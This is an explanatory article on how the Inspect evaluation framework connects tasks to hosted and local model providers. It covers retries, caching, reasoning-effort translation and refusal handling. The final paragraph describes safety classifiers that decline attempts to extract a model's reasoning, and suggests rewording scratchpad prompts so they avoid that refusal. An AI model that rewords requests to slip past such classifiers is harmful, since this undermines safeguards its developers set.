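# How Inspect connects evaluations to AI models: one interface for hosted APIs and local inference engines

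## What Inspect's model layer is and why evaluators want one

Inspect is an open-source Python framework for evaluating large language models. It gives a model questions or longer tasks, collects the model's output and scores it. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, develops Inspect and distributes it under the MIT licence. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to its package page, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

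The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) dates Inspect's initial release to 21 April 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Unveils Platform to Accelerate Safe AI Development* (2024) reports that the public announcement followed on 10 May. The institute was then called the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives Inspect's purpose as "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Much of that consistency depends on the model layer, the part of Inspect that connects an evaluation to every service or program through which it can reach a model.

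### The parts of an evaluation

An Inspect evaluation, called a task, combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions, usually with the right answers. The solver is the sequence of steps from a question to the model's answer, and the scorer grades that answer. Inspect then writes a log of the messages, model calls and scores, which an evaluator can open in a viewer.

*Models*, a July 2024 documentation page from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a short example task that uses three models. The task, `theory_of_mind`, reads its questions from a file. Its solver adds an instruction to reason step by step, calls the first model, then has a second model criticise the answer so that the first can improve it. The scorer has a third model judge whether the final answer contains the expected fact. Apart from the models' names, the code contains nothing specific to the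 companies behind them.

An API (application programming interface) is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another, here usually over the internet to a company's servers. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A model picks each new token from candidates with different probabilities, and the temperature setting makes those picks more predictable or more varied. A tool call is a structured request from the model for the surrounding software to do something, such as run a command, and return the result. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. An inference engine, such as vLLM or Ollama, is software that runs those parameters to produce text.

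### One task, two models

To run the same task on a model from OpenAI and then on one from Anthropic, an evaluator changes one string:

```
inspect eval theory_of_mind.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval theory_of_mind.py --model anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5
```

The part before the first slash names the provider, the service or local program through which Inspect reaches the model. The rest names the model, which can be preceded by a qualifier when a cloud company hosts another firm's model, as in `openai/azure/gpt-6-luna`. Each provider name corresponds to a provider class that translates the request, and replies from all providers come back in a common format called ModelOutput.

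The UK AI Security Institute's current documentation, *Using Models*, also covers comparing a model with itself. The `--model-spec` option gives each entry its own settings, so GPT-6 Luna can run once at low reasoning effort and once at high. But a reasoning effort set separately on the command line overrides both entries, so both runs use that value.

Inspect has 25 built-in providers, which the documentation sorts into four groups.

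| Group | Where the model runs | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Lab APIs | Servers of the company that offers the model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Grok, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Meta, Perplexity |
| Cloud APIs | A general cloud platform | AWS Bedrock, AWS SageMaker, Azure AI |
| Open models, hosted | Servers of a company that runs open-weight models for others | Groq, Together AI, Fireworks AI, Cloudflare, HF Inference Providers, SambaNova |
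| Open models, local | The evaluator's own hardware | Hugging Face, vLLM, Ollama, llama-cpp-python, SGLang, TransformerLens, nnterp |

Some of the names are easy to confuse. Grok is xAI's model family, while Groq is an unrelated hosting company. Hugging Face appears twice, first as a library for running models locally and then as HF Inference Providers, a route to hosted models. TransformerLens and nnterp are research libraries for studying a model's internals. The same open-weight model may be available in several groups, and its score can differ between hosts.

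Inspect may still work with a service missing from the table. Many companies copy the format of OpenAI's API, and Inspect has a generic provider for those. Inspect can also reach a service through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which accepts requests in one format and forwards them to other services. If neither option works, a programmer can write a new provider class.

### How the list grew

The July 2024 documentation listed ten providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Hugging Face, Ollama, Together AI, AWS Bedrock, Azure AI and Cloudflare. All ten are still there. The UK AI Security Institute's changelog dates most of the additions:

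- **August 2024:** vLLM and Groq
- **November 2024:** Grok and llama-cpp-python
- **May to August 2025:** SGLang, Perplexity, TransformerLens, Fireworks AI and SambaNova
- **October 2025:** HF Inference Providers
- **January and February 2026:** nnterp and SageMaker

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Meta joined later in 2026. OpenRouter support dates from February 2025 and the generic OpenAI-compatible provider from that April.

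Each provider depends on an outside company's software, and Inspect has also removed providers because of problems with that software. Inspect added a separate provider for Google's Vertex platform on 2 August 2024 and removed it exactly a year later, because Google had dropped support for generative models from the underlying software package. Vertex models remain available through the Google and Anthropic providers. In 2025, Inspect twice added and removed a provider for Goodfire, an interpretability company. It removed the provider the first time because of conflicts between software packages, and the second time because Goodfire's own package was no longer maintained.

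### Letting one model grade another

In the 2024 version of `theory_of_mind`, the code named the helper models outright: Gemini 1.0 Pro as critic and Claude 2.1 as grader. Anyone who wanted a different grader had to edit the task. Model roles, which arrived in April 2025, removed that need. A task can now ask for "the grader" and leave the choice to whoever runs it:

```
inspect eval theory_of_mind.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna \
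    --model-role grader=google/gemini-3.6-flash
```

Roles can have any name, so an evaluator running a security exercise could define a `red_team` and a `blue_team` and swap the models between them. A role can also hold several models. When given a list of graders, Inspect's model-graded scorers have each one grade the answer independently and take the majority verdict, with ties going to the model listed first.

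If nobody assigns the grader role and the task sets no other default, Inspect uses the model under evaluation as the grader. Changing the model string then changes the grader too, so in two runs comparing GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each model grades its own answers. A gap between their scores could come from better answers or more lenient grading. Assigning the same grader to both runs removes that ambiguity, though that grader may still be biased.

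### The case for a shared interface

Self-grading is one example of a more general problem. Suppose a team writes one script to test OpenAI's models and another to test Anthropic's. The scripts will probably differ in small ways, such as how they word the prompt, how they find the answer in the reply, and what they do when they find none. Any difference in score then reflects both the models and the scripts, and nobody can separate the two effects afterwards.

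Two models might each choose the right option on 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions, with the second writing its letter in lower case on ten of those 80. A parser that recognises only capitals would score the first model 80 and the second 70.

The example is invented, but Inspect's own parser had the same fault and did not accept lower-case letters until 16 May 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog. The same release fixed a numerical scorer that could match the right answer to digits inside a longer number, so that 25 could count as correct when the answer was 5. A change on 9 October 2026 fixed some tasks that combine text with images and had been sending them in a different order from the one written in the task. Baseline scores may shift on a rerun as a result, according to the changelog.

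In an older and more telling changelog entry, from August 2024, Inspect began to mark a multiple-choice reply as wrong if it contained no recognisable answer, instead of raising an error. According to the changelog, Llama 3 and 3.1 models failed in this way especially often. Counting such replies as wrong, rather than leaving them out of the average, would therefore lower the scores of these models but not the score of a model that always follows the format. These entries don't include the size of any change in benchmark scores, but they show that evaluation code can unintentionally favour one model over another. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, cite earlier research that found scores sensitive to prompt formatting, answer options and system instructions.

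A shared interface can still have a faulty parser. Inspect's parser also put models that wrote in lower case at a disadvantage, but it applied the same rule to every model, evaluators could inspect the rule, and one correction fixed it for all later runs. The benefit holds only if the models ran under the same version of Inspect. This can't be assumed, because new versions come out often. Inspect went from version 0.3.271 on 26 September 2026 to 0.3.287 on 31 October.

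Common code also cannot always give every model the same settings. The Claude grader in the 2024 example ran at temperature 0.9. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers*, Anthropic's API now rejects temperature altogether, and Inspect drops the setting with a warning.

### What an API score measures

An API score describes a particular model, reached at a particular address with the settings in the request. Most people use these models through products such as ChatGPT, where the company adds hidden instructions and perhaps much more. Wang and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, measured how well API scores carry over to such products.

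The researchers tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families between March and May 2026, sending identical prompts to each chatbot's web page and to the closest matching API model. The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six cover general knowledge and reasoning, and for these they used a condensed set of 858 questions instead of the original 28,659. The other three test social bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and factual reliability. They asked every question five times, each time in a new chat with personalisation off. They switched off tools such as web search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini has no such switch, so they added an instruction not to search. They sent each prompt to the web page and the API within seconds of each other, and used the same code to extract and grade the answers.

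All seven systems scored higher through the API than as products, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). For comparison, the API scores of GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points across the same benchmarks. The products were also a little less consistent. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

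The gap between API and product scores varied too much to estimate a product score by subtracting 3.4 points from the API score. It reached 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, while on some combinations of system and benchmark the product did better. Rankings also changed. On the social-bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it in the product, 90.8% to 93.9%. The average rank correlation between API and product was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was lowest where the systems were nearly tied. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which they all scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11, so the API ranking barely predicted the product ranking.

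Wang and colleagues tried to imitate the product by adjusting the API request. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions. This brought consistency close to the product's level, but the average absolute gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing temperature and a related sampling setting, on four models and two benchmarks, had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning made a difference in one case out of eight, by 2.2 points.

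The cause of the gap is unknown. The companies do not generally disclose which version of a model answers in the chat window, so the researchers had to match products to API models by name and documentation. Some of the gap may come from comparing different versions of a model rather than from the product around it.

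## What happens during one generate() call

When a task needs text from a model, its code calls `generate()`. In the simplest case this takes two lines of Python:

```python
model = get_model("openai/gpt-6-luna")
output = await model.generate("Which gas do plants absorb?")
```

Most of what follows is the same for every provider. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*, the UK AI Security Institute's reference page for the model layer, and the related documentation describe these steps:

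1. `get_model()` finds the provider class and returns a model object.
2. `generate()` merges the settings that apply to the call.
3. The call waits for a free connection to the provider.
4. If the output cache is on, Inspect looks for a stored reply to the same request.
5. The provider class translates the messages, tools and settings, and sends them.
6. If the request fails for a temporary reason, Inspect waits and tries again.
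7. The provider class turns the reply into a ModelOutput.
8. Inspect logs the exchange.

The documentation doesn't explicitly state that step 3 comes before step 4. But UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* lists cached replies among the calls that leave the connection limit unchanged, which suggests that they take up a connection, since there would otherwise be little reason to list them. The reference page also mentions finding a cached reply on a retry, so Inspect seems to repeat the cache lookup with each attempt.

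### The model object and its settings

`get_model()` caches the objects it creates, so a second call with the same arguments returns the same object unless the caller passes `memoize=False`. If the caller gives no model name, it returns the model under evaluation, so a task doesn't have to name any company's model.

Inspect can also prevent a model from accidentally grading itself. If a task calls `get_model(role="grader", required=True)` and nobody has assigned a grader, Inspect raises an error instead of using the model under evaluation as the grader.

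Inspect merges settings from the model object, the evaluation as a whole and the individual call into one `GenerateConfig`. Each field starts as `None`, which means it is unset. If the evaluation sets a temperature of 0.5 and the call sets a limit of 500 tokens, the merged settings contain both. Anything still unset falls back to a default that may depend on the model, so a task that doesn't set `max_tokens` can allow longer answers from one model than from another.

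The input is either a string, which Inspect converts to a user message, or a list of messages. Each message has one of four roles: system for standing instructions, user, assistant for the model's own replies, and tool for the results of tool calls. `generate()` returns one output and does not run any tool calls in it. A companion method, `generate_loop()`, runs them and calls the model again until the output contains no tool calls. An agent therefore repeats the whole sequence on every turn. An evaluator can cap the tokens or money spent. Since 6 October 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, Inspect has blocked a call before sending it if the run has already reached the cap.

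### What a provider class has to do

Every provider class inherits from `ModelAPI` and has its own `generate()` method, which takes `input` (a list of messages), `tools` (a list of `ToolInfo` descriptions), `tool_choice` (which tools the model should prefer) and `config` (the settings). The method converts these into the provider's format, sends the request and returns a `ModelOutput`. It can also return a `ModelCall`, a record of the raw request and response.

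A minimal class for an invented company, Acme, with an equally invented `acme_sdk` package, might look like this:

```python
# acme.py
from acme_sdk import AcmeClient, TooManyRequests
from inspect_ai.model import (
    GenerateConfig, ModelAPI, ModelCall, ModelOutput, RetryDecision
)

class AcmeAPI(ModelAPI):
    def __init__(self, model_name, base_url=None, api_key=None,
                 api_key_vars=[], config=GenerateConfig(), **model_args):
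        super().__init__(model_name, base_url, api_key, api_key_vars, config)
        self.client = AcmeClient(key=api_key, **model_args)

    async def generate(self, input, tools, tool_choice, config):
        request = {
            "model": self.model_name,
            "turns": [{"who": m.role, "text": m.text} for m in input],
            "temperature": config.temperature,
        }
        reply = await self.client.chat(**request)
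        output = ModelOutput.from_content(self.model_name, reply["text"])
        return output, ModelCall.create(request, reply)

    def should_retry(self, ex):
        if isinstance(ex, TooManyRequests):
            return RetryDecision.rate_limit()
        return RetryDecision.no()
```

A second file registers the name:

```python
# providers.py
from inspect_ai.model import modelapi

@modelapi(name="acme")
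def acme():
    from .acme import AcmeAPI
    return AcmeAPI
```

The import sits inside the function, so Python loads `acme_sdk` only when someone requests an `acme/` model. Inspect's built-in providers work the same way, as UK AISI's *Model APIs* explains, so an evaluator who uses only Anthropic's models doesn't need to install the packages for OpenAI or vLLM. A developer who publishes a provider as a Python package also adds an entry point, a line in the package's configuration that lets Inspect find the provider before resolving the model name.

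The Acme class would work for plain questions, but it has faults that could distort a score without raising an error. It ignores `tools`, so an agent would never receive its tool definitions and would probably fail for that reason alone. It also ignores `max_tokens`. `from_content()` gives every reply the stop reason `stop` unless the code specifies another, so an answer that was cut off would look complete in the log.

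The base class also has optional methods through which a provider class can describe a provider's quirks. These are some of them, with their defaults:

| Method | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `should_retry()` | False | Whether Inspect retries after a particular error |
| `is_auth_failure()` | False | Whether an error means that Inspect should refresh the API key |
| `max_tokens()` | None | The output limit when nobody has set one |
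| `connection_key()` | `"default"` | Which calls share a connection limit, such as all those on one account |
| `collapse_user_messages()` | False | Whether Inspect joins consecutive user messages into one |
| `tools_required()` | False | Whether tool definitions must accompany any conversation that contains tool use |
| `tool_result_images()` | False | Whether a tool result may contain an image |

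Some providers reject two user messages in a row, so `collapse_user_messages()` merges them into one. If a task sends a document as one message and a question as the next, the model behind such a provider gets the same words in a single message, which makes the prompt slightly different from the one the task sent.

### Waiting for a connection

Providers limit how fast a customer may send requests and reject the excess with HTTP error 429. An evaluation can have hundreds of questions ready at once, so Inspect caps the number of simultaneous requests to each model. As of December 2026, it adjusts this cap automatically by default. This feature, called adaptive concurrency, arrived in version 0.3.217.

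The cap starts at 20 and doubles until the first rate-limit error, up to a maximum of 100. After a rate-limit error, Inspect multiplies it by 0.8, at most once every 15 seconds and never below 10. A run that hits the provider's limit at 80 connections might go like this:

| Event | Cap afterwards |
|---|---|
| The run starts | 20 |
| Calls succeed | 40, then 80 |
| A rate-limit error arrives | 64 |
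| More rate-limit errors arrive within 15 seconds | 64 |
| Another arrives after the 15 seconds | about 51 |
| The provider's servers fail for a minute | about 51 |
| A round of calls succeeds without retries | about 54 |

After the doubling phase, the cap grows by about 5% per clean round. The 15-second pause between cuts prevents a burst of errors from a single overload from collapsing the cap at once. Going from 100 down to the floor of 10 takes 11 cuts, so it takes at least two and a half minutes.

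Server errors (HTTP codes from 500 up), timeouts and network failures only pause the cap's growth, because sending fewer requests would not fix an outage at the provider. To separate rate limits from these errors, `should_retry()` can return a `RetryDecision`. It can also return a plain `True`, but Inspect treats that as a temporary error other than a rate limit and never lowers the cap. UK AISI's example for people writing provider classes returns a plain true-or-false value for rate-limit errors, so a class copied from it would keep the cap too high.

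NVIDIA's *Owning the Model Stack* describes a similar scheme and traces it to the congestion control that internet connections use. NVIDIA's version raises the limit by one connection after 25 consecutive successes and cuts it by a quarter after a 429. If the provider's reply includes a wait time, it then pauses for that long. Inspect has a field for this wait time but, as of December 2026, does not use it.

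Evaluators can set a fixed connection limit with `--max-connections`, which turns off the adaptive scheme. The evaluation log records every change in the limit and its cause, so a slow run is easy to diagnose.

### Retries and timeouts

By default, Inspect retries recoverable errors indefinitely. It waits 3 seconds before the first retry, about 25 minutes before the tenth, and 30 minutes before each one after that. The early waits appear to double each time (3 × 2⁹ seconds is 25.6 minutes), so a call that fails ten times would spend about 51 minutes waiting. An overnight run can sit nearly idle without reporting a failure. The command `inspect trace http --failed` lists the failed requests.

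Four settings put bounds on this:

- `max_retries` limits the number of repeat attempts, so a value of 1 allows two attempts in total.
- `timeout` limits the whole call in seconds, retries included.
- `attempt_timeout` limits a single attempt.
- `stream_idle_timeout` limits how long a streamed reply, one that arrives piece by piece, can go silent.

A strict `attempt_timeout` most affects the models that think longest, and the hardest questions would be the most likely to go unanswered. If a model normally needs five minutes for a hard question and the limit is three, Inspect abandons each attempt and retries indefinitely unless another setting stops it.

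The settings also work differently across providers. The `openai` and `anthropic` packages retry twice by default, so what Inspect counts as one attempt can be three requests to the provider. For Google, `timeout` applies both to each request and to the whole call. If it isn't set, the limit on a Google request is an hour, according to the UK AI Security Institute's provider documentation. Most other hosted APIs get 60 seconds to open a connection and 600 seconds for the rest of the request.

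Inspect allows 60 seconds to open a connection, rather than the 5 that most providers' packages allow, because heavy local computation can pause an evaluation's Python process for several seconds. If a 5-second deadline expires during such a pause, the package reports a failure even though the connection has already opened.

### The reply and the record

The `completion` field of a ModelOutput holds the text, and `message` holds the full assistant message, including any tool calls. Other fields give the time taken, the provider's identifier for the response and the token usage. The `input_tokens` count excludes tokens that the provider read from or wrote to its prompt cache, so anyone comparing prompt lengths has to add the cache counts to it.

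The stop reason takes one of six values:

| Stop reason | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `stop` | The model finished |
| `max_tokens` | The reply reached the output limit |
| `model_length` | The conversation filled the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once |
| `tool_calls` | The model asked for a tool |
| `content_filter` | The model or provider refused |
| `unknown` | None of the others applied |

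By default, Inspect passes a refusal to the scorer like any other output, and it typically scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A low score can therefore reflect refusals, so it is worth checking for them before interpreting the score. The `fail_on_refusal` setting turns a refusal into an error, according to UK AISI's documentation on refusals.

A ModelOutput holds the reply in Inspect's format. The ModelCall holds the request as the provider class sent it and the response before conversion, so it is the best evidence of what the class did with a task's settings. If a task sets a temperature and the raw request has none, the class dropped it. Raw requests can be large, especially with images, so a provider class can filter them before Inspect stores them. UK AISI's reference for `eval()` also lists a `log_model_api` option for the raw record. Since 6 October 2026, the log has included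 the provider's request identifiers even without the raw calls, which helps when asking a provider about a particular failure.

### The output cache

Inspect can store model replies on the evaluator's machine and reuse them when the same request is repeated. This output cache is off by default, and `--cache` turns it on. It is useful when developing a scorer, because the evaluator can rerun the grading many times on the same replies without paying for new ones.

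Inspect reuses a reply only if all of these match, according to UK AISI's *Caching*:

- the model's name and the address of the service
- the messages
- the generation settings
- the tools and the tool choice
- the epoch number

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. Evaluators often run several because a model can answer the same question differently each time. By default, Inspect caches each epoch's answers separately. Setting `per_epoch=False` makes the epochs share a cache, so in a ten-epoch run Inspect would reuse the first epoch's answer in the other nine. A model that gets a question right half the time should score around five out of ten, but with a shared cache it would score zero or ten and look perfectly consistent.

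The cache doesn't protect against the same mistake between runs. Stored replies last a week by default, so a second run within that week can return the first run's answers and appear to confirm its score. The cache can also keep returning an old version's answers after a company points an alias such as `gpt-5.5` at a newer version. A dated name such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` avoids this. Model args, the provider-specific options passed with `-M`, aren't in the documented list either, so it's safest to clear the cache after changing one.

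### Prompt caching

Prompt caching happens on the provider's side. In a long conversation, each request repeats everything that came before, so the provider stores its computation for the repeated part and processes only the new part. The model still writes a new answer every time, so prompt caching doesn't reuse one epoch's answer in another.

Caching does change the cost of a call. Anthropic charges about 25% more for writing to the cache than for ordinary input, and 90% less for reading from it. UK AISI gives the example of a call with 22 ordinary input tokens, 1,711 written to the cache and 11,442 read from it. At those rates, the input costs as much as about 3,300 ordinary tokens, roughly 75% less than if all 13,175 were charged at the ordinary rate.

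Anthropic's cache normally expires after five minutes, which is a problem for agents that run slow tools. If more than five minutes pass between requests from the same sample (one dataset item), Inspect uses a one-hour cache for the rest of that sample. Writing to the one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price. Inspect makes this switch only on Anthropic's own API, not when another cloud company hosts the model. UK AISI warns against setting a very low floor for adaptive concurrency because, when many samples share a few connections, each sample may wait so long that its cache expires.

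Inspect chooses automatically which parts of a prompt to cache, but an evaluator can mark the boundary of the cached part instead. This is useful when a model grader applies one long rubric to thousands of answers, since only the rubric is worth caching. Marks work for Anthropic's models and for OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 on. Anthropic allows up to four marks per request, and Inspect raises an error if there are more. If a mark is somewhere Anthropic doesn't support, such as inside a tool result, Inspect discards all the marks without a warning and goes back to automatic caching.

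Some providers also accept a key that helps them match similar requests. For OpenAI, this is the optional model arg `prompt_cache_key`. For Meta's models, Inspect has sent such a key automatically since 21 October 2026, and it requests that Meta keep the cache for 24 hours.

### Batch mode

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Together AI offer a discount, typically 50%, to customers who submit requests in bulk and wait for the results. With `--batch`, Inspect collects calls into batches and sends each batch as one job. As of December 2026, it aims for 100 requests per batch, sends a partly filled batch after 15 seconds, and checks for results every 15 seconds. The task's code doesn't change, but each `generate()` call takes longer to return, usually up to an hour and sometimes as long as 24 hours, according to UK AISI's *Batch Mode*.

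That is often acceptable for a set of questions with a model grader. All the answers can go in one round of batches and all the grades in a second, so at an hour per round the run takes about two hours. An agent can't send all its calls in one round, because each call depends on the result of the one before. Forty turns at an hour each take 40 hours, and at the 24-hour limit they would take 40 days. Agents also often need sandboxes, which are isolated environments where they can run commands safely. A machine can run only a limited number of sandboxes at once, which makes the batches smaller.

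OpenAI has an alternative called flex processing, which charges batch rates for ordinary single requests. The replies are slower and the service is sometimes unavailable, but an agent doesn't have to wait for a whole batch at every turn. Inspect raises the time limit for these requests to 15 minutes.

UK AISI's batch documentation gives a default maximum of 50 batches in progress per provider, while its reference page lists 100. With 100 requests per batch, the difference matters only when more than 5,000 requests are waiting, and users in that situation can set `max_batches` explicitly.

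Inspect ignores `--batch` for providers that don't support it, so a comparison across several models may mix batched and ordinary calls. These differ in cost and waiting time, and sometimes in the features they support. Google's batch mode, for example, doesn't currently support thinking or web search, so a Gemini model's batch score may not be comparable with its score from ordinary calls.

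## How requests are translated for each hosted API

A task can set `reasoning_effort` once for every model, but hosted APIs accept different values and have different defaults. Inspect's scale runs from `none` through `minimal`, `low`, `medium`, `high` and `xhigh` to `max`, and each provider class converts the requested value into one that its API accepts. UK AISI's *Reasoning* lists the conversions. As of December 2026, three of the possible settings have these effects on five models:

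| Model | `none` | `xhigh` | Unset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | No reasoning | `xhigh` | `medium` |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Still reasons, at `medium` by default | `xhigh` | `medium` |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No reasoning | `high` | `medium` |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No reasoning | `max` | `high` |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | No reasoning | `high` | No reasoning |

If a task doesn't set the reasoning effort, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models reason at medium effort, DeepSeek's at high effort and Mistral's not at all. A low Mistral score may then only mean that reasoning was off. Setting the effort to `none` for every model doesn't make the comparison even, because Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning can't be turned off.

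GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 have one effort level above `xhigh`, while the other models are already at their highest level at `xhigh`. Inspect sends Gemini 4 Argon the same request for `high`, `xhigh` and `max`, so a chart of its score against effort would show no real change after `high`. Mistral's API has only on and off settings, so every value from `minimal` up produces the same request.

Some hosts, including Groq and SambaNova, have no equivalent of `none`. For these hosts, Inspect omits the field, so a model that reasons by default still reasons. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 accepts only `max`, so Inspect sends `max` regardless of what the task specifies.

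Two models given the same effort level may reason for very different lengths of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat the level as a ceiling and may not reason at all on questions that appear easy. Inspect logs the number of reasoning tokens when the provider reports it, and this count is a better guide to how much a model reasoned than the effort setting.

### One effort level, three budgets

Claude models up to version 4.5 take a budget, a maximum number of thinking tokens, instead of an effort level. Something has to convert `medium` into a number, and the result depends on the route to the model. When Inspect calls Anthropic directly, its provider class uses a fixed table in which `medium` is 10,000 tokens. When Inspect goes through OpenRouter, it passes the word along and OpenRouter calculates the budget:

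```
budget = clamp(max_tokens × ratio, 1024, 128000)
```

The clamp keeps the result between 1,024 and 128,000. The ratio for `medium` is 0.5, so a request to Claude Haiku 4.5 with `max_tokens` set to 32,000 gets a budget of 16,000, which is 60% more than on the direct route.

LiteLLM, another gateway, has its own table. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* gives a default of 2,048 tokens for `medium` in requests that use OpenAI's Responses API format. Inspect uses the older Chat Completions format for Claude models behind LiteLLM, but the same budgets probably apply.

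| Effort | Direct to Anthropic | OpenRouter, `max_tokens` 32,000 | LiteLLM default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `minimal` | 2,048 | 3,200 | 1,024 |
| `low` | 4,096 | 6,400 | 1,024 |
| `medium` | 10,000 | 16,000 | 2,048 |
| `high` | 16,000 | 25,600 | 4,096 |
| `xhigh` | 32,000 | 30,400 | 8,192 |
| `max` | 32,000 | 30,400 | 16,384 |

On OpenRouter, the budget also changes with the output limit. Lowering `max_tokens` from 32,000 to 8,000 cuts the `medium` budget to 4,000, so someone who only wanted shorter answers also gets less thinking. For Anthropic models, the output limit must be strictly higher than the budget, according to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*. A limit of 1,000 is always too low, because the clamp raises every budget to at least 1,024.

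Claude 4.6 and later models accept effort levels, so they don't need this conversion. But OpenRouter ignored its `reasoning.effort` field for those models until 22 June 2026, so logs of their OpenRouter runs from before then can contain an effort level that had no effect.

### Settings that don't reach the model

Anthropic's API stopped accepting `temperature` with the version released on 21 October 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The warning Inspect logs also covers the related sampling settings `top_p` and `top_k`.

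OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 on reject `temperature`, `top_p` and `logprobs` (a request for the probabilities of the output tokens) while they reason. Most of them reason by default, so if a task sets only `temperature=0`, Inspect drops it for GPT-6 Luna, again with a warning. Adding `reasoning_effort="none"` makes Inspect send the temperature, but it also turns off reasoning, which is likely to affect the score far more. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so Inspect never sends them a temperature.

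Losing the temperature setting may not affect average accuracy much. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the temperature on the four models they tested. The loss matters more to an evaluator who set it to 0 to get repeatable answers. The evaluator can't fix a random seed instead on Claude models, since UK AISI's reference page doesn't list Anthropic among the providers that support one. Running several epochs at least shows how much the answers vary.

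Some dropped settings produce no warning. For example, OpenRouter accepts a temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 but ignores it. Inspect's raw request would contain the temperature, and nothing in the log would show that the model never received it.

### Translating tools

A task can give a model tools and let it decide whether to use them, or force it to call one. Evaluators sometimes force a call to get an answer in a fixed format, for example through a `submit` tool with one field for the answer.

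DeepSeek's API rejects forced tool calls when thinking is on, and Meta's API always rejects them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's provider documentation, Inspect sends `"auto"` to both instead, which lets the model answer without calling a tool. If the model writes the correct answer as ordinary text, a scorer that reads only the `submit` field would mark it wrong. Turning off thinking makes forced calls possible on DeepSeek, but then the evaluation tests a different configuration. Anthropic's API also returns an error for forced calls on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so a task that has to run on all these models should accept answers given either as text or in the `submit` field.

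Inspect can emulate tool calls for models or hosts that don't support them. It puts the tool descriptions inside an XML tag in the prompt, asks the model to write its calls inside another tag, and extracts the calls from the text. How well this works depends on the model and the complexity of the tools, and UK AISI recommends using native support where it exists. Inspect emulates tools by default for Llama models on Azure AI. The same Llama model could therefore score lower as an agent there than on a host with native tool calls, even though its ability is the same.

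### OpenAI's two APIs and earlier reasoning

OpenAI has two main APIs for text. Inspect uses the older one, Chat Completions, for GPT-4 models and the newer Responses API for GPT-5 and later. The two APIs treat reasoning from earlier calls differently, which matters for an agent that makes many calls in a row but may make little difference for a single question.

Suppose an agent works out that a bug is probably in one of two files and calls a tool to open the first. On the next turn, it needs the tool's result and also benefits from the reasoning that led to the call. OpenAI doesn't reveal the raw reasoning, but its Responses API can return it in encrypted form, and Inspect sends the encrypted block back with the next request. Chat Completions doesn't carry the reasoning over, so the model has to reconstruct its plan from the visible messages. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* claims "improved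 model intelligence and performance" with the Responses API but gives no figures.

An evaluator can force the older API with `-M responses_api=false`, but GPT-6 Luna then accepts tools only with reasoning turned off. Inspect's generic provider for OpenAI-compatible services uses the newer API only if the evaluator sets `responses_api=true`. Without that setting, an agent that reaches an OpenAI model through the generic provider could lose its earlier reasoning.

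The Responses API can also label each assistant message as commentary or as a final answer. OpenAI warns that without these labels, a model may treat a remark made before a tool call as its final answer and stop early. Inspect preserves the labels it receives. For conversations that began outside the Responses API, setting `responses_phase=true` makes Inspect add any that are missing.

### Recognising a refusal

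Inspect gives a blocked request the stop reason `content_filter`, but providers signal blocks in different ways. Meta's API alone has three: an HTTP 400 error with a policy code, a `content_filter` finish reason, and a special refusal part inside the reply. Inspect's Meta provider converts all three to the `content_filter` stop reason.

When a Meta model writes a refusal itself, such as "I can't help with that", the response carries no refusal signal, so Inspect records an ordinary completed answer. Counting `content_filter` stops misses these refusals, and a safety evaluation has to check the text for them. The count can also include refusals that the prompts didn't cause. Meta restricts an API key after repeated policy violations, and streamed requests made with that key then return a refusal to every prompt, even harmless ones. If every sample in a run ends in `content_filter`, a restricted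 key is a more likely cause than the prompts.

Google lets customers adjust its filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and elections. Inspect sets these filters to `none` by default, so Gemini models are scored without that blocking. UK AISI's documentation refers to "all four categories" but lists five, so it is safer to set `civic_integrity` explicitly in an evaluation about elections.

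Anthropic's recent models have separate safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms. The reasoning category could affect harmless benchmarks, because some evaluations tell the model to fill in a "thinking" or "scratchpad" section before it answers, to improve accuracy, and such prompts are a common cause of these refusals. Asking for a short explanation instead may avoid the refusal.

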